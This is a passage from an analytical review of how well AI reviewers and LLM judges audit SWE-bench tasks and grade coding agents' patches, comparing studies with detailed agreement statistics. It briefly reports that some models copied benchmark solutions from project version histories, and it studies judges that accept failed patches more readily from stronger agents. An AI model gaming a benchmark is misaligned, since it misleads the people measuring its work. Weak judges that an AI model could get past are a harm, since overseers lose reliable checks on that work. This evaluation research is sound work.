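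It is harder to say which flaw is more common. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 156 SWE-Bench Pro tasks because the tests required something that the instructions left out or contradicted, but only 34 because the tests were insufficient. The 34 is probably an undercount, because one of their two final AI audits covered only failed attempts, where weak tests don't show up. SWE-ABS examined passing patches and rejected some on 97 of the 150 Pro tasks it sampled. The engineers also wrote no new tests, so some of the patches behind leading agents' scores of up to 99.4% on the repaired benchmark could still be wrong.

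### How far the AI reviewers agreed with the engineers

OpenAI says that the engineers' judgements overlapped with 74% of the flaw categories that the agents had flagged. This figure measures whether engineers and agents found the same kind of flaw, though it is sometimes misreported as how often they agreed that a task was broken.

The totals limit how high or low that second figure can be. If the engineers' 249 tasks included all 200 of the agents', the two routes agreed on 237 of the 286 tasks, or 83%. With the least possible overlap, they agreed on 57%. Even 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because a reviewer who called all 286 tasks broken would have matched the engineers 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be at most about 0.51.

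The engineers and the agents differed most on weak tests. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label, applied to 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents applied it to 4.1%. Part of this gap may exist because the engineers were more willing to give a task several labels. But an AI reviewer that often overlooks weak tests would be least useful on the tasks whose tests most need improvement.

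The agents' lower total doesn't show that they were less accurate. They could search the repository for conventions that clarified instructions that seemed vague, so they may have been right to clear some tasks that the engineers called broken. OpenAI had no independent standard for deciding who was right. A researcher also made the final call on each task, so the 200 flags don't show what the agents would have flagged on their own.

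In the audit by Dan and colleagues, one language model compared every task's instructions with its tests and reference fix, and another examined failed attempts by strong agents. Together they flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers then spent 404 hours deciding whether each flag was correct. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because the model had wrongly flagged the instructions as giving away the solution. The models also missed many problems, and a final review of the whole benchmark added missing requirements to the instructions of 94 more tasks.

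Examining failed attempts still found 39 tasks that the first model had missed. In one, from the security scanner vuls, agents followed the instructions and reported an application as `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. That conflict is much easier to see after the tests have rejected an agent's reasonable patch.

AI reviewers do best on clear cases. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of judges flagged 89% of 112 tasks that human audits had found too strict, but only 4% of 94 that looked fine. All three annotators had agreed on the strict tasks taken from Verified's original screening, and nearly every leading agent had solved the tasks that looked fine. The two judges agreed with each other more on this set (kappa 0.82) than on all of Verified (0.61), where more tasks are borderline.

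Which tasks a reviewer flags also depends on the question it has to answer. *SPICE*, an AI tool that applies the criteria used to screen Verified, flagged 143 of 644 training tasks. *PAIChecker* (2026), which checks whether a pull request matches its issue, flagged 281 of the same 644. Only 78 tasks were on both lists, compared with about 62 expected by chance.

Requiring a model to produce evidence is one way to rely less on its opinion. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an agent that suspected a test of being too strict had to write a patch that followed the instructions but differed on the suspect detail, then run the tests on it. This method found tests that rejected a reasonable patch in 1,091 of 2,265 training tasks, and models from two companies agreed on 963 of them. Anyone can check that the tests reject a patch, but a model still decided whether the patch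 was reasonable.

All these reviewers judged tasks rather than patches. A reviewer can notice that a test is unfair without being able to tell whether a particular patch works.

### Auditors with a stake in the result

OpenAI's models compete on the benchmarks it audited, and it chose which Verified tasks to audit based on its own model's failures. It also stood to benefit from the retirement of SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on that benchmark and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in an index run by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. When the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in June, a month before OpenAI published its audit, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

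OpenAI had helped create Verified and publicly recommended SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits meant admitting a mistake. It also dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

The best support for OpenAI's estimate comes from Scale AI, which had an interest in defending its own benchmark. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. For 223 of these, they changed only the grading files, often to stop the grader from running irrelevant tests. The other 257 make up 35% of the benchmark, close to the 34.1% that OpenAI's engineers had called broken, though the two groups used different criteria and may not have picked the same tasks.

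## How far AI judges agree with human verdicts on patches

The AI reviewers in those audits looked for faults in benchmark tasks, whereas a judge of patches decides whether one proposed change is right. The obvious way to check its verdicts is to have people label the same patches, but researchers have rarely done this. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of language-model judges in software engineering up to August 2025. Of these, 27 dealt with generated code and only five with patches. Some of the five were about a different question, such as whether a patch would pass unseen tests or whether it concerned security.

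The best evidence comes from a Google study in which every patch had passed the test for its bug. Studies at Meta, on the Linux kernel and on the output of program-repair tools also compare AI judges' verdicts with people's. The studies use different definitions of a correct patch, so a higher agreement figure doesn't necessarily mean a better judge.

### People disagree without a shared rubric

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, first tested how well people agree with each other. Three of the researchers reviewed the same 52 patches for five bugs that Google's sanitizers had reported. Each read the bug reports and reference fixes, wrote a *rubric* for each bug (a list of what a valid fix must do) and labelled every patch valid or invalid.

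The raters agreed poorly, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.31. They disagreed about the root cause of a bug and about whether to tolerate unnecessary changes, and they sometimes misunderstood the code.

Each researcher then labelled the patches again with a colleague's rubric. Their new verdicts often differed from their own earlier ones, with kappas of only 0.35 to 0.49. Two people using the same rubric agreed better, with kappas of 0.53 to 0.84. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the standard each person applied rather than how well they read the code.

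The three researchers reviewed their disagreements and settled on a rubric template with sections for the root cause, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new people labelled the same patches using rubrics written to this template, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.66.

This result also matters for the manual inspections of SWE-bench patches. The reviewers mostly relied on their own reading of the issue, so other reviewers might have found noticeably different error rates.

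### A model drafts the rubric and people correct it

Writing a rubric for every bug takes time, so Shi and colleagues gave the first draft to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also acted as the judge:

1. The model reads the bug report and the reference fix and drafts a rubric in the agreed format.
2. A developer corrects the draft and records the reasons for each edit, and a second developer checks the edits.
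3. The model receives the bug report, a patch and the corrected rubric. It writes out its reasoning, labels the patch valid or invalid, and justifies the label.

The first two steps happen once per bug, and the third can then run on any number of patches.

The researchers edited 44 of the 50 drafts, though the median edit amounted to only 14% of the draft's length. They deleted text from 39 drafts and added text to only 3. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary requirements, such as extra tests or a rule that changes must be minimal. Ten drafts would have accepted only fixes that looked like the developers' own, and 9 contained errors such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug.

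One rubric shows what "valid" meant. The bug was in a C++ structure with a new field that no constructor set, so the program later read whatever happened to be in memory. The rubric requires a patch to give the field a particular default value, to do so where the structure declares the field, and to make the change in that file and not in the test. With invented names, the difference looks like this:

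```cpp
// Meets the rubric: the default is part of the declaration
struct Options {
  int limit = kUnset;
};

// Stops the error, but breaks one of the rubric's requirements
struct Options {
  int limit;
  Options() : limit(kUnset) {}
};
```

Both versions fix the bug, but the rubric's is more robust, because someone who adds a constructor later can't forget to set the default. A reviewer would have good reason to ask for it. Google's "valid" label therefore means something between correct and mergeable, and some of the patches labelled invalid probably work.

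### Most of the judge's errors were false acceptances

For the main test, Shi and colleagues had their repair agent make 20 attempts at each of 50 sanitizer bugs. They sampled up to three different patches per bug from those that made the failing test pass, which gave 115 patches for 48 bugs. Three of the researchers labelled every patch using the corrected rubrics, without seeing the judge's verdicts. All three agreed on 81 patches, and they settled the other 34 by discussion.

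The headline kappa of 0.75 applies only to the 81 patches with unanimous verdicts. On all 115 patches, kappa was 0.57. The last column below covers the 34 disputed patches, with figures derived from the other two columns.

| | All patches | Unanimous | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 115 | 81 | 34 |
| Valid / invalid, by human consensus | 44 / 71 | 35 / 46 | 9 / 25 |
| Invalid patches the judge accepted | 22 | 8 | 14 |
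| Valid patches the judge rejected | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of valid patches accepted (recall) | 93% | 94% | 89% |
| Share of accepted patches that were valid (precision) | 65% | 80% | 36% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The judge disagreed with the human consensus on 25 patches, and 22 of these were invalid patches that it accepted. It rejected few valid patches but accepted 31% of the invalid ones. With only 71 invalid patches in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 42%.

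Shi and colleagues point out that 14 of the judge's 22 false acceptances were on patches that had also divided the human raters. That makes the errors more understandable, but the raters eventually rejected 25 of the 34 disputed patches, and the judge accepted more than half of those 25. A judge would be most useful on patches like these, where one busy reviewer could easily make the wrong decision.

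The judge also agreed less with the final consensus than individual raters did on average. Its kappa was 0.57, while the raters' labels from before the discussion averaged 0.76. The comparison somewhat favours the raters, because they took part in the discussion that settled the consensus.

Shi and colleagues sorted the judge's errors, and the human raters' disagreements, by cause:

| Cause | Judge's errors (25) | Human disagreements (34) |
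|---|---|---|
| Overlooking a requirement in the rubric | 10 | 15 |
| Different views on unnecessary changes | 9 | 9 |
| Unclear or conflicting wording in the rubric | 6 | 8 |
| Different views on whether the code works | 0 | 2 |

In the first category, the judge overlooked a requirement in the rubric. A second reading might catch some of these errors. In the second, the patch fixes the bug but also changes something else, and the rubric doesn't cover whether that matters. Shi and colleagues suggest a general rule that unnecessary changes make a patch invalid. This would make the labels more consistent, but it would also reject patches whose extra changes are harmless.

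None of the judge's errors fell into the last category, but that doesn't show that it could always tell whether code worked. The rubrics already identified the root cause and listed what a fix had to do, so the people who wrote them had done much of the work of determining whether a patch was correct.

### Running the judge on every passing patch

Of the 1,000 patches the agent wrote, 504 passed the test for their bug. Shi and colleagues ran the judge on those 504, and it rejected 219 (43.5%). In the smaller sample, human raters had rejected 62% of the passing patches and the judge only 45%. If the judge's error rates were similar on the full set, about 60% of the 504 were invalid by the rubrics' standard.

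A rejection by the judge didn't always mean the patch was broken. A language model grouped the judge's reasons for the 219 rejections, and 61% concerned specific requirements in the rubric, often about style or design. Another 27% were for failing to address the root cause, 7% for incomplete fixes and about 5% for introducing new problems. Some rejections were mistakes. In five cases, the judge reported compilation errors in patches that had already compiled and passed the test, because its rubric required an extra dependency that those patches didn't need.

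The agent's results look better when counted by bug instead of by patch. It produced at least one passing patch for 96% of the bugs, and at least one that the judge also accepted for 80%. In the earlier Google study by Rondon and colleagues, human inspection lowered the figure for sanitizer bugs by the same 16 points, from 78% to 62%. The match is probably partly luck. When any one of 20 attempts can count as a success, an imperfect judge has many chances to accept a bad patch. If a bug has ten passing patches, all invalid, and the judge accepts each with a probability of 31%, it would reject all ten only about 2% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. Patches for the same bug often resemble each other, so the real chance is higher, but false acceptances still do more harm when a score is based on the best of many attempts.

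### What the rubric and the reference fix contribute

Shi and colleagues repeated the test with less help for the judge. In one version it used the model's uncorrected draft. In another, the model had written a rubric without the template, and in a third the judge saw the reference fix and no rubric. The paper gives precision and recall for each version, from which one can work out the errors in each direction:

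| What the judge had | Kappa, all 115 | Kappa, 81 unanimous | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Valid patches rejected (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 0.57 | 0.75 | 22 | 3 |
| Uncorrected rubric | 0.38 | 0.52 | 19 | 15 |
| Rubric without the template | 0.29 | 0.33 | 35 | 8 |
| Reference fix only | 0.39 | 0.44 | 29 | 7 |

The human corrections helped almost entirely by keeping the judge from rejecting valid patches. False rejections fell from 15 to 3, while false acceptances rose slightly, from 19 to 22. Shi and colleagues say that the corrections also removed errors that had misled the judge into accepting invalid patches. Precision rose from 60% to 65%, but only because the judge accepted more valid patches. The uncorrected draft was about as good for catching invalid patches that had passed the tests.

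The template mattered more for catching invalid patches. Without it, the judge accepted about half of them. The template requires the model to state the root cause and list requirements, so the model presumably writes down more of what a bad patch might get wrong.

The simplest approach, showing the judge the reference fix, let through 41% of the invalid patches. It rejected fewer valid patches than the uncorrected rubric did. One likely reason is that a model drafting a rubric from a single fix turns incidental details of that fix into requirements, which the judge then enforces. A judge that sees the fix itself is freer to treat those details as one option among several.

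These comparisons probably overstate how much a rubric improves a judge's ability to spot bad code. The human raters used the corrected rubrics to produce the labels, so a judge given the same rubric has the standard behind those labels. The reference fix alone doesn't show that setting a default in a constructor will count as a failure. Part of the gap between 0.39 and 0.57 therefore comes from the rubric giving the judge more information about how the labels were made.

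The experiment also can't show how much the reference fix helps, because every version of the judge depended on it. The model drafted all its rubrics from the fix. Needing a reference fix limits the method to benchmarks and other cases where someone has already solved the problem. A developer deciding whether to merge an agent's patch for an open bug has no such fix. For a benchmark that many agents will attempt, correcting each rubric once could save a lot of reviewing, but Shi and colleagues haven't yet measured how long the corrections take.

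### Meta's filter

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge built at Meta to discard bad patches before an engineer has to read them. The patches come from an agent that repairs code after a test fails. The judge is a version of Meta's Llama model, and its instructions include ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. It receives the patch without a rubric or reference fix.

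To check the judge, Meta's engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches, 57 as acceptable and 187 as unacceptable. "Acceptable" meant that an engineer would be happy with the patch, so they could reject one that worked but relied on an outdated library. In production, patches reach the judge only after passing the test, but Maddila and colleagues don't say whether all 244 had passed.

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
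|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to engineers (57) | 46 | 11 |
| Unacceptable to engineers (187) | 115 | 72 |

Maddila and colleagues emphasise the judge's precision in rejecting patches. It was right about 72 of the 83 patches it rejected, a precision of 0.867. Their results table assigns this figure to the wrong class, but the counts in the text show that it applies to rejections. They aimed for high precision so that the filter would rarely discard good patches.

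The judge's precision is less impressive than it looks, because 77% of all the patches were unacceptable and rejecting patches at random would have given a precision of about 0.77. The judge caught 72 of the 187 bad patches, a recall of 0.385, and accepted the other 115. Among the patches it accepted, 71% were unacceptable, so an engineer reading only those would find nearly the same share of bad patches as in the full set. Over all 244 patches, the judge agreed with the engineers 48% of the time, and kappa works out at about 0.12.

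Even these figures may be too high. Maddila and colleagues revised the judge's instructions several times, and if they used the same 244 patches to do so, the judge would probably do worse on new ones.

Google's Gemini judge had a checklist for the specific bug, while Meta's Llama judge had to use the patch and 20 examples to predict what engineers would like. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Gemini is a better reviewer than Llama, although it may be.

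### Matching the developers' fix in the Linux kernel

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement, but on an easier question. Its benchmark, Live-kBench, collects crashes in the Linux kernel found by an automated tool that feeds it unusual inputs. Agents try to fix the crashes, and a judge decides whether each patch is equivalent to the developers' fix. Two patches count as equivalent only if their structure and logic are exactly the same, apart from variable names.

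The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is given the reference fix and the developers' message explaining it. It produces nine verdicts, and the majority verdict is used. For the human labels, Huang and colleagues used comparisons from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, who had manually examined an agent's patches for 79 kernel bugs.

The judge agreed with the manual comparisons on 71 of the 79 patches (89.9%). Labeling every patch different would have given 68% agreement. The judge labeled 3 patches equivalent that the researchers had not, and it missed 5 of the 25 they found equivalent. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83%. Kappa, which the paper doesn't report, comes to about 0.76.

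Huang and colleagues tried four models and kept the one that did best on these 79 patches, which makes the result slightly optimistic. But the choice made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the researchers on 71 patches, Claude Opus 4.5 on 69, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on 68, so a newer model didn't help much, at least for this task.

Deciding whether two short patches have the same logic requires little knowledge of the kernel. But it doesn't settle the more important question of whether a patch is correct, since a correct patch can differ from the developers' fix. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the share of equivalent patches as a lower bound on the share of valid ones, and the share that stop the crash as an upper bound. For Claude Opus 4.5, those bounds were about 20% and 74%.

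Most of the patches a reviewer would want help with fall between those bounds. Some stop the crash by returning early, before the faulty code runs. Others hide the error by replacing a bad value with an acceptable one, or fix the immediate problem but leave related data inconsistent. The judge would correctly call all of these different from the developers' fix, but it would give the same verdict to a sound repair that took another approach.

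The strict standard suits one of the benchmark's purposes, detecting whether models have memorised fixes, but it makes the 90% figure a poor measure of how well the judge would recognise a working patch.

### SWE-Judge and agreement with individual developers

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, combined several ways of judging in a system called SWE-Judge. It uses GPT-4o mini, a small model, with five strategies:

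- Score the patch directly, with or without the reference fix.
- Score it, then check whether the reasons given for the score are true.
- Compare its behaviour with that of the reference fix.
- Write tests from the task and the reference fix, then predict whether the patch would pass them, without running anything.
- List the properties that make the reference fix correct, then check whether the patch has them.

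Counting the two versions of the first strategy separately gives six options, which can form 57 teams of two or more. For each dataset, SWE-Judge tries every team on ten examples with known correct scores, keeps the team that matches those scores best, and averages its members' scores.

In the most relevant test, experienced developers had rated the correctness of 189 patches from program-repair tools. SWE-Judge agreed with individual developers slightly more than they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.667 versus 0.601. Zhou and colleagues conclude that SWE-Judge could reliably replace human evaluators for program repair.

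That conclusion is too strong. A judge can agree with individual people more than they agree with each other without having better judgement than they do. If three developers rate each patch and one of them sometimes makes a mistake, a rater who always gives the majority verdict will agree with the three more often, on average, than they agree with each other. Kappa also doesn't show whether SWE-Judge errs more by accepting bad patches or by rejecting good ones. A judge that disagrees with people mostly by accepting bad patches is a poor replacement for them, even if it disagrees no more often than another person would.

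The choice of team also had a large effect. The selected team's scores had a correlation of 0.775 with the developers' combined ratings, compared with 0.61 for the average of all the strategies and 0.35 to 0.39 for a plain request for a correctness score. The team was chosen from 57 using only ten examples, so another ten might have led to a different team and a lower score. Most of the strategies use the reference fix, and the overall results don't show how much of the improvement came from it.

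### Comparing the studies

The differences in set-up explain much of the spread in the results.

| Study | Who labelled the patches | What the label meant | Had the patches passed tests? | What the judge saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Three of the researchers | Meets the rubric for the bug | Yes, the failing test from the bug report | Bug report, patch, corrected rubric |
| Maddila and colleagues | Meta engineers | Acceptable to an engineer | Not stated | Patch, 20 labelled examples |
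| Huang and colleagues | Researchers, for an earlier paper | Same logic as the developers' fix | Not stated | Patch, reference fix and its message |
| Zhou and colleagues | Experienced developers | Correct | Not stated | Task, patch, usually the reference fix |

In the next table, "wrong" and "right" are each study's own labels. The kappas for Meta and the kernel are calculated from the published counts.

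| Study | Patches | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, all patches | 115 | 22 of 71 (31%) | 3 of 44 (7%) | 78.3% | 0.57 |
| Shi and colleagues, unanimous only | 81 | 8 of 46 (17%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 87.7% | 0.75 |
| Maddila and colleagues | 244 | 115 of 187 (61%) | 11 of 57 (19%) | 48.4% | 0.12 |
| Huang and colleagues | 79 | 3 of 54 (6%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 89.9% | 0.76 |
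| Zhou and colleagues | 189 | – | – | – | 0.67 |

The kernel judge has nearly the same kappa as Google's judge has on unanimous patches, but the two err in opposite directions. The kernel judge applies a narrow standard and tends to reject too many patches, while Google's judge follows rubrics that people had deliberately loosened, and it accepts too many.

None of these judges could run the patch, which may be a serious handicap. *From Code to Courtroom* describes an experiment in which a judge tried to tell correct Python solutions from incorrect ones. Letting it run code raised its agreement with the right answers from under 42% to about 72%. Those solutions were self-contained programs, and running a patch in a large repository takes more work, but running it might expose some of the faults that a judge misses when it only reads the code.

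### Easy cases raise the score

The Google study is the only one known to have used exclusively patches that had passed a test. This matters because any competent judge looks better when the set also includes obvious failures.

Suppose someone added 115 hopeless patches to Google's 115, such as patches that edit the wrong file or do nothing at all, and the judge rejected every one. The results would change as follows:

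| Set | Raw agreement | Kappa | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 passing patches | 78% | 0.57 | 22 of 71 (31%) |
| The same patches plus 115 obvious failures | 89% | 0.70 | 22 of 186 (12%) |

The judge is no better at spotting bad patches that pass the tests, and it still accepts the same 22. The tests would have rejected the added patches, so the judge's success with them doesn't help a developer who has already run the tests. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for how easy the cases are. Precision, the share of accepted patches that are valid, is more informative here. It is 65% in both sets.

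Leaving out disputed patches has a similar effect. The rise from 0.57 to 0.75 at Google comes entirely from removing the 34 patches that people found hard. The higher figure still shows that the judge follows a clear standard fairly well, but a reviewer can't know in advance whether three colleagues would agree about a new patch.

The share of wrong patches also affects how much a developer can trust a rejection. Shi and colleagues call the judge's rejections highly reliable because 49 of the 52 were right, but 62% of the patches in their sample were invalid. Suppose instead that 15 of 100 passing patches were wrong, a share between Wang and colleagues' 11% and SWE-ABS's 20%. With the same error rates, the judge would reject about 10 of the 15 wrong patches and 6 of the 85 right ones, so more than a third of its rejections would be mistakes. It would still be worth using, because only about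 6% of the patches it accepted would be wrong, compared with 15% of all the patches, but someone would have to check the rejections.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Another option is to use the judge to decide which patches people should read. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, uses GPT-5.6-Luna to produce two separate ratings of each patch. The model is given the task, the relevant code, the patch, the reference fix and the test results. If the ratings differ by more than 20 points, the patch goes to an expert.

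The ratings were within 20 points of each other for 312 of 353 patches (88%). Experts reviewed the other 41 and judged 29 incomplete, compared with 8 of 100 test-passing patches. Disagreement between the ratings seems to be a useful warning that a patch is incomplete, although the 41 may include patches that had already failed the tests, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

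The 88% measures how consistent the model is with itself, not how often it agrees with people. Two calls to the same model can easily make the same mistake, and the patch then never reaches an expert. At Google, 8 of the 22 false acceptances were patches that the human raters had all rejected without discussion. If the judge accepts patches like these confidently, a second call won't help.

None of these studies is known to use labels from people who maintain the code in question. METR's maintainers and Wang and colleagues have both labelled passing patches from SWE-bench Verified, and scoring judges against their verdicts would test more directly whether a judge catches what that benchmark's tests miss. METR's verdicts would be particularly useful because the maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, which would help show whether a judge overlooks broken behaviour or only poor style.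 Such labels are expensive to collect, so larger studies often score judges against test results, sometimes with a further check. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), for instance, another language model audits the grading using the reference fix and the developers' tests.

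## How AI judges perform when test results are the reference

When test results are the reference label, nobody has to pay people to read code or settle arguments about what counts as correct. Ugare and Chandra (2026) give this as a reason for their choice of label in *Agentic Code Reasoning*. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a September 2026 preprint by Jiapeng Li, scores its judges on more than 8,700 patches, because public records already showed which of them had passed SWE-bench's tests. By comparison, Meta's engineers labelled 244 patches to check one judge.

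Researchers also build many of these judges to replace tests, for example when training agents on thousands of tasks, because running tests requires a working installation of every project, while a judge needs only text. Test results are the right reference for a judge meant to predict them. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of security repairs, scores judges this way and reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 agreed with the tests on 76% to 81% of patches. In some of the disagreements, the judges wrongly rejected working patches that looked different from the reference fix.

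These scores are much less useful as a measure of how well a judge recognises correct patches, because a judge loses a point when it rightly rejects a wrong patch that passes the tests. Every patch in the Google study by Shi and colleagues had passed a test. The judge's agreement with the human raters was 78%, but its agreement with the tests would be 55%, because every rejection would count as an error.

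Conversely, when an overly strict test rejects a sound patch and the judge accepts it, these studies count that as a false acceptance. "False acceptance" therefore means accepting a patch that the tests rejected. Counting false acceptances doesn't directly measure whether judges catch wrong patches that pass the tests.

### Judges that see only the issue and the patch

Li asked whether a team can rely on a fixed judge to compare a new version of its coding agent with the old one. The patches came from 35 public submissions by mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that works only through a command line and has been run with many different models. Li used the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified for every submission, and the share of issues on which a submission passed the tests ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%.

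Each judge received the repository name, the issue and the patch, but no tests, reference fix or other code. It replied once with a short explanation, a verdict and a probability that the patch resolved the issue. The instructions defined success as fixing the problem in the way the maintainers would expect, passing the tests for the issue and keeping existing features working. A judge could therefore reject a patch because the maintainers would want a different fix, and Li's scoring would count the rejection as an error if the patch passed the tests.

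| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median agent) | Range across agents | Passing patches rejected (median agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Two of the judges accepted about two thirds of a typical agent's failed patches. GPT-6 Sol accepted fewer, but it also rejected more than a fifth of the passing ones. These medians make the judges look slightly better than they are, because every judge rejected the 271 empty submissions.

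Suppose an agent passes the tests on 65% of issues and each judge makes errors at its median rates. The judges would then do only slightly better than accepting everything:

| Judge | Agreement with tests | Kappa | Share of accepted patches that fail the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 65% | 0 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71% | 0.28 | 28% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68% | 0.23 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0.38 | 22% |

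The false rejections are harder to interpret. Suppose 15 of 100 passing patches are wrong. A judge that rejects 9 of those 15 and 4 of the 85 correct ones would have a false rejection rate of 13% against the tests, the same as GPT-5 mini's. A judge that accepts all 15 wrong patches and rejects 13 correct ones would also have a rate of 13%. The first judge would be a useful reviewer and the second would be worse than useless, but we can't distinguish them using test labels.

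### Stronger agents' failed patches are accepted more often

Each judge's false acceptance rate varied widely between agents. Part of this variation could reflect which issues each agent failed, since strong agents fail mostly on hard issues. The judges accepted failed patches more often on issues that few agents solved. Depending on the judge, the false acceptance rate was 38 to 48 percentage points higher on issues that no other agent solved than on issues that every other agent solved. Li had predicted the opposite. Some of the failed patches that judges accepted on unsolved issues may well be correct, because Aggarwal and Hu's audit suggests that such issues often have unreasonably strict tests.

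To remove this effect, Li compared agents on the same issue. Suppose ten agents fail an issue, and a judge accepts one agent's patch and three of the other nine. That agent's acceptance rate is 100% and the others' is 33%, a difference of 67 percentage points. Averaging these differences over all the issues an agent failed shows whether the judge is unusually lenient towards that agent's failed patches.

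By this measure, the judges were more lenient towards stronger agents. The rank correlation between an agent's resolve rate and the judge's leniency was 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol, with a mean of 0.82. The judges' false acceptance rates were 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

Judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' passing patches, but this increase was smaller than the one for failed patches. So the gap between a judge's acceptance rates for passing and failed patches narrowed as agents improved (mean correlation −0.75). A judge that looked adequate on one agent may be noticeably worse at reviewing a stronger successor.

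To check whether the method itself could have produced the pattern, Li shuffled each judge's verdicts among agents that had the same test result on the same issue. Across 200 shuffles, the correlations averaged about zero, and none came close to 0.82.

After the main analysis, Li repeated it with the same judges and 250 issues, but with eight configurations of OpenHands, an agent with a different design. The mean correlation was 0.94, and it stayed above 0.91 whichever configuration Li left out. False acceptance was 18 to 28 points higher for the four strongest configurations than for the four weakest.

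The repeat shows that the pattern isn't limited to mini-SWE-agent, but neither set of results shows that an agent's strength causes judges to accept its failures. Besides resolving different numbers of issues, the submissions differ in their models, release dates and computing budgets, any of which could affect how a patch looks to a judge. Both sets of results also use the same issues, so any oddity in those issues would affect both.

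Several explanations fit the data. A stronger agent's mistakes may be subtler. Its code may also look more polished, and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that judges that don't run code can respond to style instead of function. A third possibility is that more of its failed patches are correct but were rejected by strict tests, in which case the judges were right to accept them. However, a separate model reviewed a sample of the disputed patches and found no sign of this. Rewriting weak agents' failed patches in a strong agent's style, without changing what they do, would help separate the first two explanations.

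### Judging whether a new version is better

A judge's leniency towards stronger agents can make an upgrade look better than it does in the test results. Suppose the old and new versions of an agent both pass the tests on 60% of issues, and a judge accepts 90% of the passing patches from each. If the judge also accepts 50% of the old version's failed patches and 65% of the new version's, their judged success rates are 74% and 80%, a six-point difference even though their test pass rates are the same.

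Li examined 20 pairs of successive versions, chosen before any verdicts came in. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was run in a later setup with more reasoning effort, its test score fell by 0.4 points, but its score rose by 8.0 points under GPT-5 mini's verdicts and by 9.6 under GPT-6 Sol's. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, scores showed a clear improvement of 10 to 16 points under all three judges. The test score rose by 4.0 points, too little to rule out chance on 250 issues.

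Most comparisons were less misleading than these. The judges exaggerated the improvement by an average of 2.8 points across the 60 combinations of judge and version pair. In 8 of the 60, a judge declared an upgrade that the test results couldn't establish, and in 3, a judge missed an upgrade that the results did establish. No judge confidently preferred a version that the tests showed to be significantly worse. The judges also ranked the 35 agents in roughly the same order as the tests, with Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 (a measure based on how many pairs of agents both rankings put in the same order).

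These judges can tell a strong agent from a weak one, but they are unreliable when two versions of an agent are close in ability, which is when a team most needs an answer. Adjusting the new version's score with error rates from the old version made the comparison worse in nearly every case. Some of the upgrades that the judges seemed to exaggerate may have been real improvements that the tests didn't measure.

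### How far to trust the preprint

Li, the preprint's only author, had substantial help with the design, analysis and writing from GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges. Outsiders can't check much of the work because the code and individual verdicts are private. Li fixed the plan for the main analysis before reading the verdicts, but did so in a private repository, so nobody else can confirm the timing.

Li planned to use four judges but dropped Claude Opus 5.5 from the main analysis because it stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of the 8,750 patches. Its errors on the patches it judged also varied by agent, so dropping it probably didn't produce the main finding.

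Each judge gave one verdict per patch. When Li resubmitted 100 of the patches, the judges repeated their earlier verdicts 86% to 91% of the time. This random variation adds errors, but it wouldn't by itself make judges favour the stronger agents.

The most serious gap is that the preprint has no human labels. Li prepared 489 patches for two people to review without knowing the test results, but neither had supplied labels when the preprint appeared. The results therefore show only how often the judges disagree with the tests.

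### Judges that also see the tests and the fix

Ugare and Chandra, who work at Meta, reported much better results in March 2026. They took 200 patches that live-SWE-agent had written with Gemini 3 Pro for SWE-bench Verified. Half had passed the tests and half had failed. Their judge used the issue's tests and the reference fix to compare each patch with that fix and predict whether the two would get the same test results. The more elaborate versions of the judge could also search the repository for up to 100 steps, but they couldn't run its code.

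| How the judge worked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call with the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Tools, with free-form reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Tools, with structured reasoning | 91.5% | 93.0% |

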